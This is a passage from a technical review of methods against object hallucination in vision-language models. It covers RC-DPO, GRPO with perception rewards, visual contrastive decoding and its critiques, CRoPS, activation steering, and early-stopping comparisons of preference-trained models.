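In *Reasoning Matters*, some of the same researchers later examined why ordinary DPO does so little for the reasoning (Kong, Fang et al., 2026). When they trained a reasoning model with OPA-DPO, the gap between the trained and reference models grew faster on the answers than on the reasoning chains. Training on pairs that shared one chain and differed only in the answer gave about the same CHAIR score, so the model had apparently learned little from the differences between chains.

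Their method, RC-DPO, keeps the good answer fixed and changes the chain before it:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid v,q,z^{+})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid v,q,z^{+})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid v,q,z^{-})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid v,q,z^{-})}\right)$$

To find a good chain $z^{+}$, the model explores many sequences of steps, and a verifier scores each for logic, accuracy and agreement with the image. The bad chain $z^{-}$ is an ordinary one without the 20% of its tokens that attend most to the image. This term teaches the model to base its answer on a sound chain but not to write one, so RC-DPO also keeps ordinary DPO.

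The share of captions naming an absent object fell from 36.7% to 21.7% for R1-Onevision, from 34.0% to 21.3% for MM-Eureka and from 30.7% to 18.7% for ThinkLite. These drops are much larger than C3PO's, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Both teams captioned 300 COCO images, yet untrained MM-Eureka scored 34.0% in one test and 44.0% in the other. This metric also doesn't measure how many real objects the captions still named.

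### Whether reasoning helps or hurts

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. All eight scored lower on five perception benchmarks, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained only with reinforcement learning declined less than those first trained on example reasoning chains.

This comparison changes both the training and the amount of reasoning, so Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the chains within a single model. They averaged the model's internal states over long chains and over short ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its internal states as it wrote. Accuracy rose with chain length and then fell, peaking at shorter chains for perception questions than for mathematics. Forcing an empty chain lowered accuracy on both, so some reasoning helped these models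 even with perception. Altering the internal states could also harm performance in ways unrelated to length, so the exact peaks are uncertain.

To summarize the trade-off, Liu and colleagues plotted perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy at different reasoning lengths and measured the area under the curve. Ocean-R1-7B scored highest, at 0.63, and produced the shortest reasoning chains of the 7B models. R1-Onevision scored lowest of the 7B models, at 0.46, although its developers used about 80,000 perception examples. Liu and colleagues caution that they did not retrain any of these models and that all of them share the Qwen2.5-VL base.

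By contrast, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues compared each model with and without the line "Let's think step by step", while the main result of Liu and colleagues compares models with different training. The medical tasks were also text questions with no image to lose track of, such as noticing that none of the options is correct or recalling an article's title. Writing out the steps gives a model a chance to check the options against what it knows, but it helps much less when the model has misread a clock. The studies also used different models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro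 is far stronger than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because another medical study found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), reasoning models hallucinated 68.7% of the time and non-reasoning models 64.7%, and the reasoning sometimes built on an early false premise. Like the main comparison by Liu and colleagues, that study compared reasoning models with different non-reasoning models. It also used only 131 prompts, chosen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated on all of them, so the 4-point gap is weak evidence.

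These results suggest that reasoning helps when a model has the facts and needs to combine them, and helps less, or hurts, when the hard part is reading the image. A firmer conclusion would require testing the same models, with and without reasoning, on questions that differ only in whether the facts are given as text or as an image.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each image and question, it works as follows:

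1. The model writes a group of $G$ outputs, each with a chain and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It often adds points for using the required format.
3. Each output gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group: $\hat A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R))/\text{std}(R)$.
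4. The model makes every token in outputs with a positive advantage more probable and every token in the others less probable.

If two of eight outputs are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct output then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The training objective is

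$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the output. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model, as in PPO. GRPO doesn't need PPO's value model, because the group's average takes its place, and it doesn't need a reward model trained on human comparisons.

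GRPO's weakness is that it gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a chain misreads the station clock, makes a subtraction mistake and still arrives at the correct 40 minutes, GRPO reinforces the misreading along with everything else. With four answer options, a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time.

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) measured how often the reasoning was faulty after this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on example reasoning chains and then with GRPO, and tested it on seven spatial reasoning benchmarks. Its accuracy was 65.2%, one percentage point above the original model's. In 26.1% of cases the chain contradicted the final answer, as when the model reasoned to "lamp" and then answered "box". More than a quarter of the visual claims in the chains were wrong. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that such contradictions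 became steadily more common during training with answer-only rewards.

It is less clear whether this training also worsens a model's visual perception. According to the review of earlier work in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), training in one experiment improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mathematics but lowered its score on outlining objects in images. Another experiment found no significant change in perception, but used only 50 problems.

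### Rewards for correct perception

Kancheti and colleagues added three checks to GRPO. A language model judges whether the chain supports the answer, a vision-language model judges each visual claim in the chain, and a program compares any boxes the model draws around objects with the correct ones. Simply adding such scores to the reward made the chains more consistent but lowered accuracy. Faithful GRPO instead sets a minimum $\tau_k$ for each check $k$ and adjusts its weight $\lambda_k$ after every batch:

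$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + \eta\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k), \qquad \hat A = \hat A_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \hat A_k$$

Here $\bar c_k$ is the batch's average score on the check, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and limits keep each weight between zero and a maximum. A check's weight rises when the model is failing it and falls when the model passes it comfortably. The two judges score only outputs with correct answers, because otherwise the model could satisfy them with tidy, accurate reasoning that leads to the wrong answer.

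Contradictions fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, the score for visual claims rose by 13%, and accuracy was higher than with plain GRPO. The accuracy result is the most persuasive because the training directly rewarded the other two measures, much as CHAIR-DPO trained on CHAIR.

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, penalize the false claims themselves. Their checker, Perceval, learned from annotations by stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the exact phrases in an output that contradict the image. Tokens in those phrases get a lower advantage:

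$$\hat A'_{i,t} = \hat A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|\hat A_i|$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a token in a false claim and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In the example with eight outputs, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ would lower the advantage of a false claim from 1.73 to 0.87 in a correct output and from −0.58 to −0.87 in a wrong one. So the misread clock would still gain probability if the final answer happened to be right, only half as strongly. Even at $\alpha = 1$, training would stop reinforcing the misreading but wouldn't discourage it.

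For a 3B model, this improved on plain GRPO by about 4% on visual search, 3% on mathematics and charts, and 1% on other perception tests. Accuracy on the position questions in one visual search test rose from 87.0% to 90.4%, but the whole test has only 191 images, so the gain is at most seven questions. The improvement in mathematics and charts is more interesting, because Min and colleagues trained with Perceval only on the perception questions and used plain GRPO on the rest.

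## Visual contrastive decoding: changing the output without training

Unlike the methods described so far, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) leaves a model's weights unchanged and alters only how the model chooses each word. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a remedy for object hallucination that needs no training and no second model. VCD computes the model's scores for the next word twice, once with the original image and once with a heavily degraded copy, and subtracts the second set of scores from the first.

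### How the subtraction works

VCD repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model reads the real image $v$, the question $q$ and the answer so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score $s$. Ordinary decoding turns these scores into probabilities in proportion to $e^{s}$.
2. The model does the same with a noisy copy of the image, $\tilde v$.
3. VCD exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores.
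4. It discards tokens that were implausible given the real image and picks from the rest.

The third step uses the formula

$$p_{\text{VCD}}(y_t) \;\propto\; \exp\Big[(1+\alpha)\,s(y_t\mid v,q,y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\,s(y_t\mid \tilde v,q,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary decoding, and Leng and colleagues set it to 1.

Visual contrastive decoding uses noisy images because noise seemed to bring out the language prior. In one example, adding more noise to a photograph of a black banana made the model give "black" less probability and come to favour "yellow" and "green". With noisy images, models also named more absent objects that are common in COCO or often appear beside the objects in the picture.

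Suppose the model is describing a laid table with chopsticks on it, and has to choose between two words. With invented scores and $\alpha=1$, the calculation goes like this:

| Word | Score, real image | Score, noisy image | Contrasted score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forks | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 60% | 23% |
| chopsticks | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.7 | 40% | 77% |

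Noise makes "forks" more likely and "chopsticks" much less likely, so the subtraction reverses the order.

Subtraction can also promote nonsense. If "stapler" scored −3.0 with the real image and −9.0 with the noisy one, its contrasted score would be 3.0, the highest of all. The fourth step, called the adaptive plausibility constraint, prevents this. It keeps a token only if

$$p(y_t\mid v,q,y_{<t}) \;\ge\; \beta\,\max_{w}\,p(w\mid v,q,y_{<t})$$

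With the default $\beta=0.1$, VCD keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token given the real image. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) "Stapler" is less than a hundredth as probable as "forks", so VCD discards it.

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, and reported accuracy gains of up to 5.8 percentage points on POPE. GPT-4V also rated the descriptions produced with VCD as more accurate and detailed, and its accuracy grade for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 10.

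In these main results, both the ordinary model and VCD used sampling. This is an odd choice for yes-or-no questions, because a model that assigns 80% probability to "no" will still answer "yes" one time in five. The supplement also tests greedy decoding. On the easiest POPE setting, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% with sampling, but only from 87.1% to 88.5% with greedy decoding. Switching the ordinary model to greedy decoding, without VCD, therefore gave most of the improvement that VCD gave with sampling.

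### Other things to subtract

Later methods keep the subtraction and change what the model sees in the degraded run.

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image unchanged and puts a misleading role description before the question, which is supposed to make the model less certain how the text and image fit together. ICD then subtracts $\lambda$ times the scores under the altered instruction $q'$ from the normal scores, giving $s(y\mid v,q)-\lambda\,s(y\mid v,q')$, as described in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), a critique of these methods. It uses the same plausibility constraint as VCD.

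Self-introspective decoding (SID) removes visual tokens inside the model and leaves the image and instruction unchanged. After the first few layers, it ranks the image tokens by how much attention they receive and keeps only a small set of the least attended. The degraded run then has the full text but only the unimportant parts of the image. The rationale is that noise across the whole image causes all kinds of errors, while fragments of background lead the model to guess what usually appears with them. Processing fewer tokens in the degraded run also saves some computation.

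M3ID removes the image altogether. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed when they removed the image. The change shrank as the caption grew, and invented objects became more frequent. M3ID therefore gives the contrast a weight of $e^{\lambda t}-1$ at token $t$, which starts near zero and increases. At their setting of $\lambda=0.02$, the weight is 0.2 after 10 tokens, 1.7 after 50 and 6.4 after 100. M3ID applies the contrast only when the model is unsure of the next token, to avoid interfering with words like "of".

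In all visual contrastive decoding methods, too strong a contrast can suppress correct words that the model would predict even without the image. Favero and colleagues found that, after a caption mentioned a dog on a leash, an aggressive setting could leave out the man holding it for this reason.

### More "yes" answers

Yin and colleagues reran VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding and recorded how often the answer was yes. The table shows two POPE settings. In each, half of the questions are about absent objects, so accuracy and the yes ratio determine the last two columns.

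| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes ratio | Said yes, object present | Said yes, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, easiest | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76% | 2% |
| | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80% | 4% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85% | 8% |
| GQA, hardest | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 85% | 23% |
| | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 88% | 28% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91% | 35% |

Both methods made the model say yes more often everywhere. That helped on the COCO questions, where it had said yes too rarely, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it already said yes too often. VCD is supposed to reduce hallucinations, which on POPE are "yes" answers about absent objects, but it increased them in both settings. Where accuracy rose, the gain may still be worth having, but it came from the model recognising more of the objects that were there, while hallucinations nearly quadrupled.

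This happens because LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to just 28% of the questions when it saw only the noisy COCO images, so subtracting the scores from that run pushes the answer towards yes. Noise seems to make the model miss objects more than invent them. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA counted four uncut fruits in a picture, and its count fell to three, two and then zero as they increased the noise.

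M3ID shifted answers the other way. It lowered the share of POPE questions to which an older LLaVA 7B said yes from 84% to 73%, and raised accuracy from 65% to 70%. This is plausibly because the model leans towards yes even more strongly without an image, so the subtraction pushes it towards no. In both cases, a method can look good on POPE because its shift happens to oppose the model's existing bias.

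To show how little such a gain means, Yin and colleagues built two methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close.

| Change in accuracy, COCO, easiest setting | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Qwen-VL-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | +0.5 | +3.5 | +1.4 |
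| Yes when the two are close | +2.5 | +3.3 | +2.3 |

The extra sentence did better than VCD on one model and worse on the other two. Changing close answers to yes beat VCD on all three.

The plausibility constraint also contributes when the model samples its answers. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes". With $\beta=0.1$, the constraint removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as probable as "no", so the model always outputs "no". With only two possible answers, sampling becomes greedy decoding whenever one has a probability above 91%.

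Yin and colleagues measured this effect by applying the constraint without subtraction. On the hardest GQA questions, the constraint alone raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and full VCD reached 76.4%. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's gains under sampling, but it accounts for less than half of the gain on the easiest COCO questions, where sampling scored 83.6%, the constraint alone 85.4% and full VCD 87.8%. The shift towards answering yes probably explains most of the rest of that gain.

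The results in Leng and colleagues' supplement fit this account. They scored LLaVA-1.5 on the MME benchmark's questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects. The score stayed between 578 and 592 when they varied the strength of the contrast from 0.25 to 1. It rose from 592 to 635 when they raised the constraint's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding.

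A shift towards answering yes can't help with captions. With greedy decoding, Yin and colleagues found that 21.6% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The figure rose to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. This is probably the paper's most damaging result for contrastive decoding, because captioning is the task it should help with most and both sides of the comparison use the same decoding rule.

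### Whether the correction finds the hallucinations

A method could shift every answer towards yes and still shift hallucinated ones less. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested for this inside LLaVA-1.5 7B, using 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. They took the questions that the model answered with yes. In the VCD run, 3,453 of these answers were correct and 257 were hallucinations. For each one they calculated how far the subtraction moved the score of "yes" relative to "no":

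$$\Delta = \big[s(\text{yes}\mid v)-s(\text{no}\mid v)\big] - \big[s(\text{yes}\mid \tilde v)-s(\text{no}\mid \tilde v)\big]$$

A useful correction would have a negative $\Delta$ for hallucinations and not change correct answers. The AUC in the table is the probability that the correction pushes a randomly chosen hallucination away from "yes" more strongly than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

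| Method | AUC | Average $\Delta$, hallucinations | Average $\Delta$, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's correction hardly distinguishes the two groups, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC includes 0.5. The correction pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". ICD pushes in the right direction, but too weakly to overcome the model's typical lead for "yes" of about 3.2.

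The test could have detected a real effect, because an artificial correction built from a classifier's estimate of whether the object was present reached an AUC of about 0.89. The classifier used the model's internal state, which contained this information by the eighth of 32 layers. But the degraded runs retain much of the same information, so subtracting them cancels part of the signal the correction would need.

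Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's correction for each question with the average correction. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding without any correction. Varying the correction from one image to the next therefore lowered accuracy on this test.

SID is a partial exception. Its AUC of 0.691 is well above chance, and Bendre and colleagues dismiss it a little too quickly. They point out that whether an answer is a hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in SID's correction, but that share is low partly because only 7% of the yes answers were hallucinations. The same gap between hallucinated and correct yes answers would explain more of the variation if the two groups were equally large. Their stronger argument is that applying SID's average correction to every question also raised accuracy, from 85.9% to 86.4%.

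They compared decoding rules on captions for 500 COCO images. The figures are the share of captions that name an object not in the image. Here, VCD and SID use sampling with $\beta=0.1$.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
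| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on all three models, but it also removes the randomness that VCD and SID keep, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction. Comparing VCD with the constraint alone is fairer, because VCD is the same procedure plus the subtraction. Adding the subtraction raised the rate on every model. SID's rate was slightly lower than that of the constraint alone on LLaVA, by less than the sampling error of about 4 points, and higher on the other two models.

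Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustments on LLaVA with Gaussian noise of the same average and spread, and the hallucination rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The same replacement in SID changed the rate from 51.8% to 51.5%. Noise this small rarely changes which word the model picks, so the results are close to what the constraint achieves by itself and don't show that noise reduces hallucination.

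Another of their tests is less convincing. They counted how often each method raised or lowered the scores of object words that appeared in the captions, and found that all three methods raised hallucinated words more often than they lowered them. But a word is more likely to appear in the caption if its score has just been raised. The count also ignores how much a word gains relative to its rivals, which matters because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, SID raised real objects more than hallucinated ones on all three models, by 0.51 against −0.19 on LLaVA. VCD and ICD showed no such consistent difference. SID's correction therefore carries some information about hallucination, but not enough to produce better captions than greedy decoding.

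The study's analysis of model internals also covers only one model and one set of yes-or-no questions, and its caption test leaves out ICD. CHAIR counts only objects in COCO's 80 categories, and none of the three models has more than 8 billion parameters. Still, another team's results agree with the study's main point. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that captions sampled with VCD contained more errors than plain greedy captions on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and DeepSeek-VL-Chat.

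### The best reply: CRoPS

These critiques apply to particular choices of what to subtract, and a better choice might work. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods fail late in a caption for the reason Favero and colleagues identified. Once the caption contains "a table with plates and", the model predicts "forks" with or without the image. The two runs then give nearly the same scores, so subtracting one from the other does little.

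CRoPS subtracts two degraded runs at once:

$$\log p_{\text{CRoPS}} = (1+\alpha_1+\alpha_{2,t})\log p - \alpha_1\log p_{\text{image}} - \alpha_{2,t}\log p_{\text{text}} + \text{constant}$$

Here $p$ comes from the normal run. For $p_{\text{image}}$, CRoPS gives the model all the text but only the least attended image tokens, as in SID. For $p_{\text{text}}$, it removes the whole image and the words the model attends to most, such as "table" and "plates". The weight $\alpha_1$ stays at 1, and $\alpha_{2,t}$ grows with caption length as in M3ID. CRoPS also keeps a plausibility constraint.

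On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 57.0% to 39.5%, compared with 53.3% for VCD. The share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.3%, so naming fewer objects can't explain the improvement.

One CRoPS ablation resembles the random controls in Bendre and colleagues' study. When CRoPS subtracted only the run without an image, the rate was 43.2% if that run kept only the least attended words and 50.7% if it kept the same number of words at random. The choice of what to subtract evidently made a difference, which is hard to explain if the constraint accounts for the whole effect.

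The main results compare CRoPS with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, rather than with greedy decoding. A separate comparison of running times includes beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and picks the most probable. Beam search scored 50.7% on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 39.5% for CRoPS.

The other teams' results give a rough idea of what greedy decoding would have scored. Bendre and colleagues measured 57.4% for LLaVA-1.5 with sampling, almost the same as Anand and colleagues' 57.0%, and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues measured 47.4% with greedy decoding. So CRoPS probably beats greedy decoding on this model by about 8 to 10 points.

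The case is weaker on newer models. CRoPS lowered the rate by 6 points on Qwen2-VL and 4 on LLaVA-NeXT. In Bendre and colleagues' test, switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered it by 8 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 4 on InternVL3. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but greedy decoding alone might have matched CRoPS on Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT. Comparing CRoPS under greedy decoding with plain greedy decoding would show directly whether CRoPS adds anything.

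### Attention, steering and correction

Other training-free methods calibrate attention instead of subtracting scores. They increase the weight that the language model gives to the image positions as it writes. Like M3ID, they address the image's loss of influence as the text grows, but they act inside the model. Their effects vary a lot between models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one such method, PAI, halved LLaVA-1.5's error rate but did not lower it for two other models. In Anand and colleagues' comparison, another method, ClearSight, lowered Qwen2-VL's error rate from 33.2% to 13.5%, but the captions then mentioned only 38% of the real objects, down from 68%.

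Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, chosen to move them in a direction associated with accurate descriptions. Methods such as VTI and VISTA do this repeatedly while the model writes. Zhang and colleagues' method, PTI, does it once, before the first word. A language model stores two vectors for each position in its input. The key determines how much attention later tokens pay to that position, and the value is what they take from it. PTI changes both:

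1. It takes 100 COCO images and cuts each into two pictures, one with only the object and one with only the background.
2. It runs the model on both and averages the differences between their keys and between their values.
3. For a new image, it adds these average differences to the stored keys and values at every image position.
4. It makes a similar change at the last token of the prompt, using the difference between the object words in a caption and the other words.

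Zhang and colleagues compared the methods with greedy decoding. The table gives the share of 500 captions that name an absent object.

| Method, with greedy decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL-Chat | DeepSeek-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 47.4% | 39.6% | 25.8% |
| PAI (attention) | 22.8% | 41.6% | 25.6% |
| VTI (steering) | 35.4% | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| VISTA (steering) | 20.4% | 39.0% | 22.2% |
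| PTI (steering) | 15.4% | 20.6% | 19.2% |

PTI and its baseline both use greedy decoding, so PTI's gains can't come from replacing sampling with greedy decoding. They may come partly from mentioning fewer objects. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 13.7% to 5.4%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 75.3 to 72.7, so recall must have fallen. PTI also needs COCO's object outlines to compute its vectors, and the CHAIR evaluation uses COCO photographs too. On AMBER, which also includes images from other sources, the share of wrong object mentions still fell from 6.1% to 3.8%.

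Some methods correct an answer after the model has finished writing it. Woodpecker checks the finished text against the image and corrects it without retraining anything. LURE trains a second model to rewrite the answer but doesn't retrain the original model. Unlike contrastive decoding, this approach can use information that the original model lacks. For example, if the model mistook chopsticks for forks, a separate object detector might identify them correctly, and the corrector could then replace the word instead of just deleting it. The error remains if the checker makes the same mistake as the model.

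## Trained and training-free methods compared at equal coverage

Many of the reductions in hallucination described so far, including PTI's, came with a loss of coverage. To compare preference training fairly with methods that don't change the weights, we need to know how much coverage each loses and how much a cruder method would reduce hallucination for the same loss.

### What six training-free methods give up

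*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) tests six training-free methods on 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, AGLA and CAAC rely on attention, and CEI and AFTER change the model's internal states. The unmodified models used greedy decoding.

On LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination and coverage rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because each is based on only seven points (the six methods and the unmodified model). In the published results for the other two models, the correlations on CHAIR are stronger, at 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER they are 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP.

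Part of the correlation comes from methods that made hallucination worse. With VCD, LLaVA-NeXT's coverage on CHAIR rose from 64.7% to 69.9%, and the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image rose from 33.0% to 42.6%. AGLA lowered both figures, to 59.4% and 29.6%. The results for M3ID may be unrepresentative, because Fazli and colleagues set its $\lambda$ to 0.2, ten times the value its developers used.

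The paper is not quite consistent about whether any method improved on this trade-off. It states that CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination while preserving coverage, but also that no method achieved both less hallucination and more coverage than the unmodified model. CAAC narrowly did so on LLaVA-NeXT, where the share of captions with an absent object fell from 33.0% to 30.0% and coverage rose by 0.1 points. CEI lowered the share to 30.6% and coverage by 0.2 points. Both reductions in hallucination are smaller than the sampling error for 500 captions. On LLaVA-1.5, neither method preserved coverage, which fell from 79.6% to 74.4% with CAAC and to 68.6% with CEI.

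AFTER is a clearer exception. On LLaVA-1.5, it raised AMBER coverage from 48.7% to 51.4% and lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 31.3% to 30.3%. But AFTER includes a small network trained on AMBER, so this isn't independent evidence, and the method isn't strictly training-free.

Fazli and colleagues also tested general ability with MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because they are hard to answer without the image. Of the 18 combinations of method and model, only five raised the average score. However, the unmodified models scored just 32% to 34%, and guessing among four options would get 25%, so the test can't detect small gains in visual ability. Larger losses, such as InstructBLIP's drop from 32.0% to 28.3% with CEI, are more informative.

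### Preference-trained models that name fewer objects

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) examined four public models that other teams had made by preference-training LLaVA-1.5 7B. RLAIF-V was trained on an AI judge's labels, CHAIR-DPO on CHAIR scores, CSR on its own probabilities adjusted by CLIP, and HA-DPO on corrected descriptions. Each model described the same 500 COCO photographs in detail, using greedy decoding.

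| Model | Hallucinated mentions | Coverage | Distinct objects named per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four models hallucinated less, but they also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the base model's but named a third fewer objects. For one photograph of a truck, RLAIF-V wrote 82 words without naming any COCO object. The base model named the truck, but also a car, a fire hydrant and a traffic light that weren't there.

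None of the four methods significantly improved an F1 score that combines accuracy and coverage, counting each object once per caption. RLAIF-V came closest, with a gain of 1.8 points. On a second set of 500 photographs, RLAIF-V gained 0.5 points and CSR's score fell significantly, by 2.0 points. But F1 gives accuracy and coverage equal weight, which is an arbitrary choice, and a user who wants a reliable caption might accept lower coverage for higher accuracy.

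### Stopping the base model early

Lee's main experiment avoids that choice. It asks how low the base model's hallucination rate would go if the base model gave up the same amount of coverage by stopping earlier. At every step, a language model gives a score to a token that ends the answer. Lee added a constant $b$ to that score and left everything else alone. Under greedy decoding, the answer then ends at the first step $t$ where

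$$\ell_t(\text{end}) + b \;\ge\; \max_{w \ne \text{end}} \ell_t(w)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of each token in the unmodified model. Suppose that after the third sentence the end token has a log-probability of −2.5 and the most probable word has −0.1. The model would normally carry on, but any $b$ of at least 2.4 makes it stop. The text up to that point is exactly what the model would have written anyway. One ordinary run is therefore enough to calculate the hallucination rate and coverage for every positive $b$.

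This control improves nothing about the model's vision. It lowers hallucination because later sentences contain more errors, and it lowers coverage because they also contain some real objects. If $H_0$ is the base model's hallucination rate, $H$ the trained model's, and $S$ the rate of the base model when stopped early enough to match the trained model's coverage, the share of the gain that early stopping reproduces is

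$$s = \frac{H_0 - S}{H_0 - H}$$

For RLAIF-V, the early-stopped base model hallucinated in 7.7% of mentions, so early stopping reproduced $s = (14.4-7.7)/(14.4-3.4) = 61\%$ of the reduction. Training lowered the rate by a further 4.3 points. Lee chose $b$ on half the photographs and made the comparison on the other half, to avoid fitting $b$ to noise in particular images.

| Model | Share reproduced, first COCO set | Second COCO set | Gain left at equal coverage, first set | Second set | AMBER |
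|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 58% | 4.3 points | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 61% | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| CSR | 86% | 74% | 1.3 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| HA-DPO | – | – | −1.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO keep an advantage on all three sets of images. CSR's advantage is uncertain, and Lee detected none for HA-DPO, whose total gain is so small that the share early stopping reproduced means little. RLAIF-V does especially well on AMBER, where its coverage fell by only 1.8 points and early stopping reproduced 20% of its gain.

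Matching captions by length instead of coverage would have hidden most of this effect, because the trained models write captions of nearly normal length that mention fewer things. When Lee stopped the base model at the trained models' word counts, it reproduced at most 24% of the gain.

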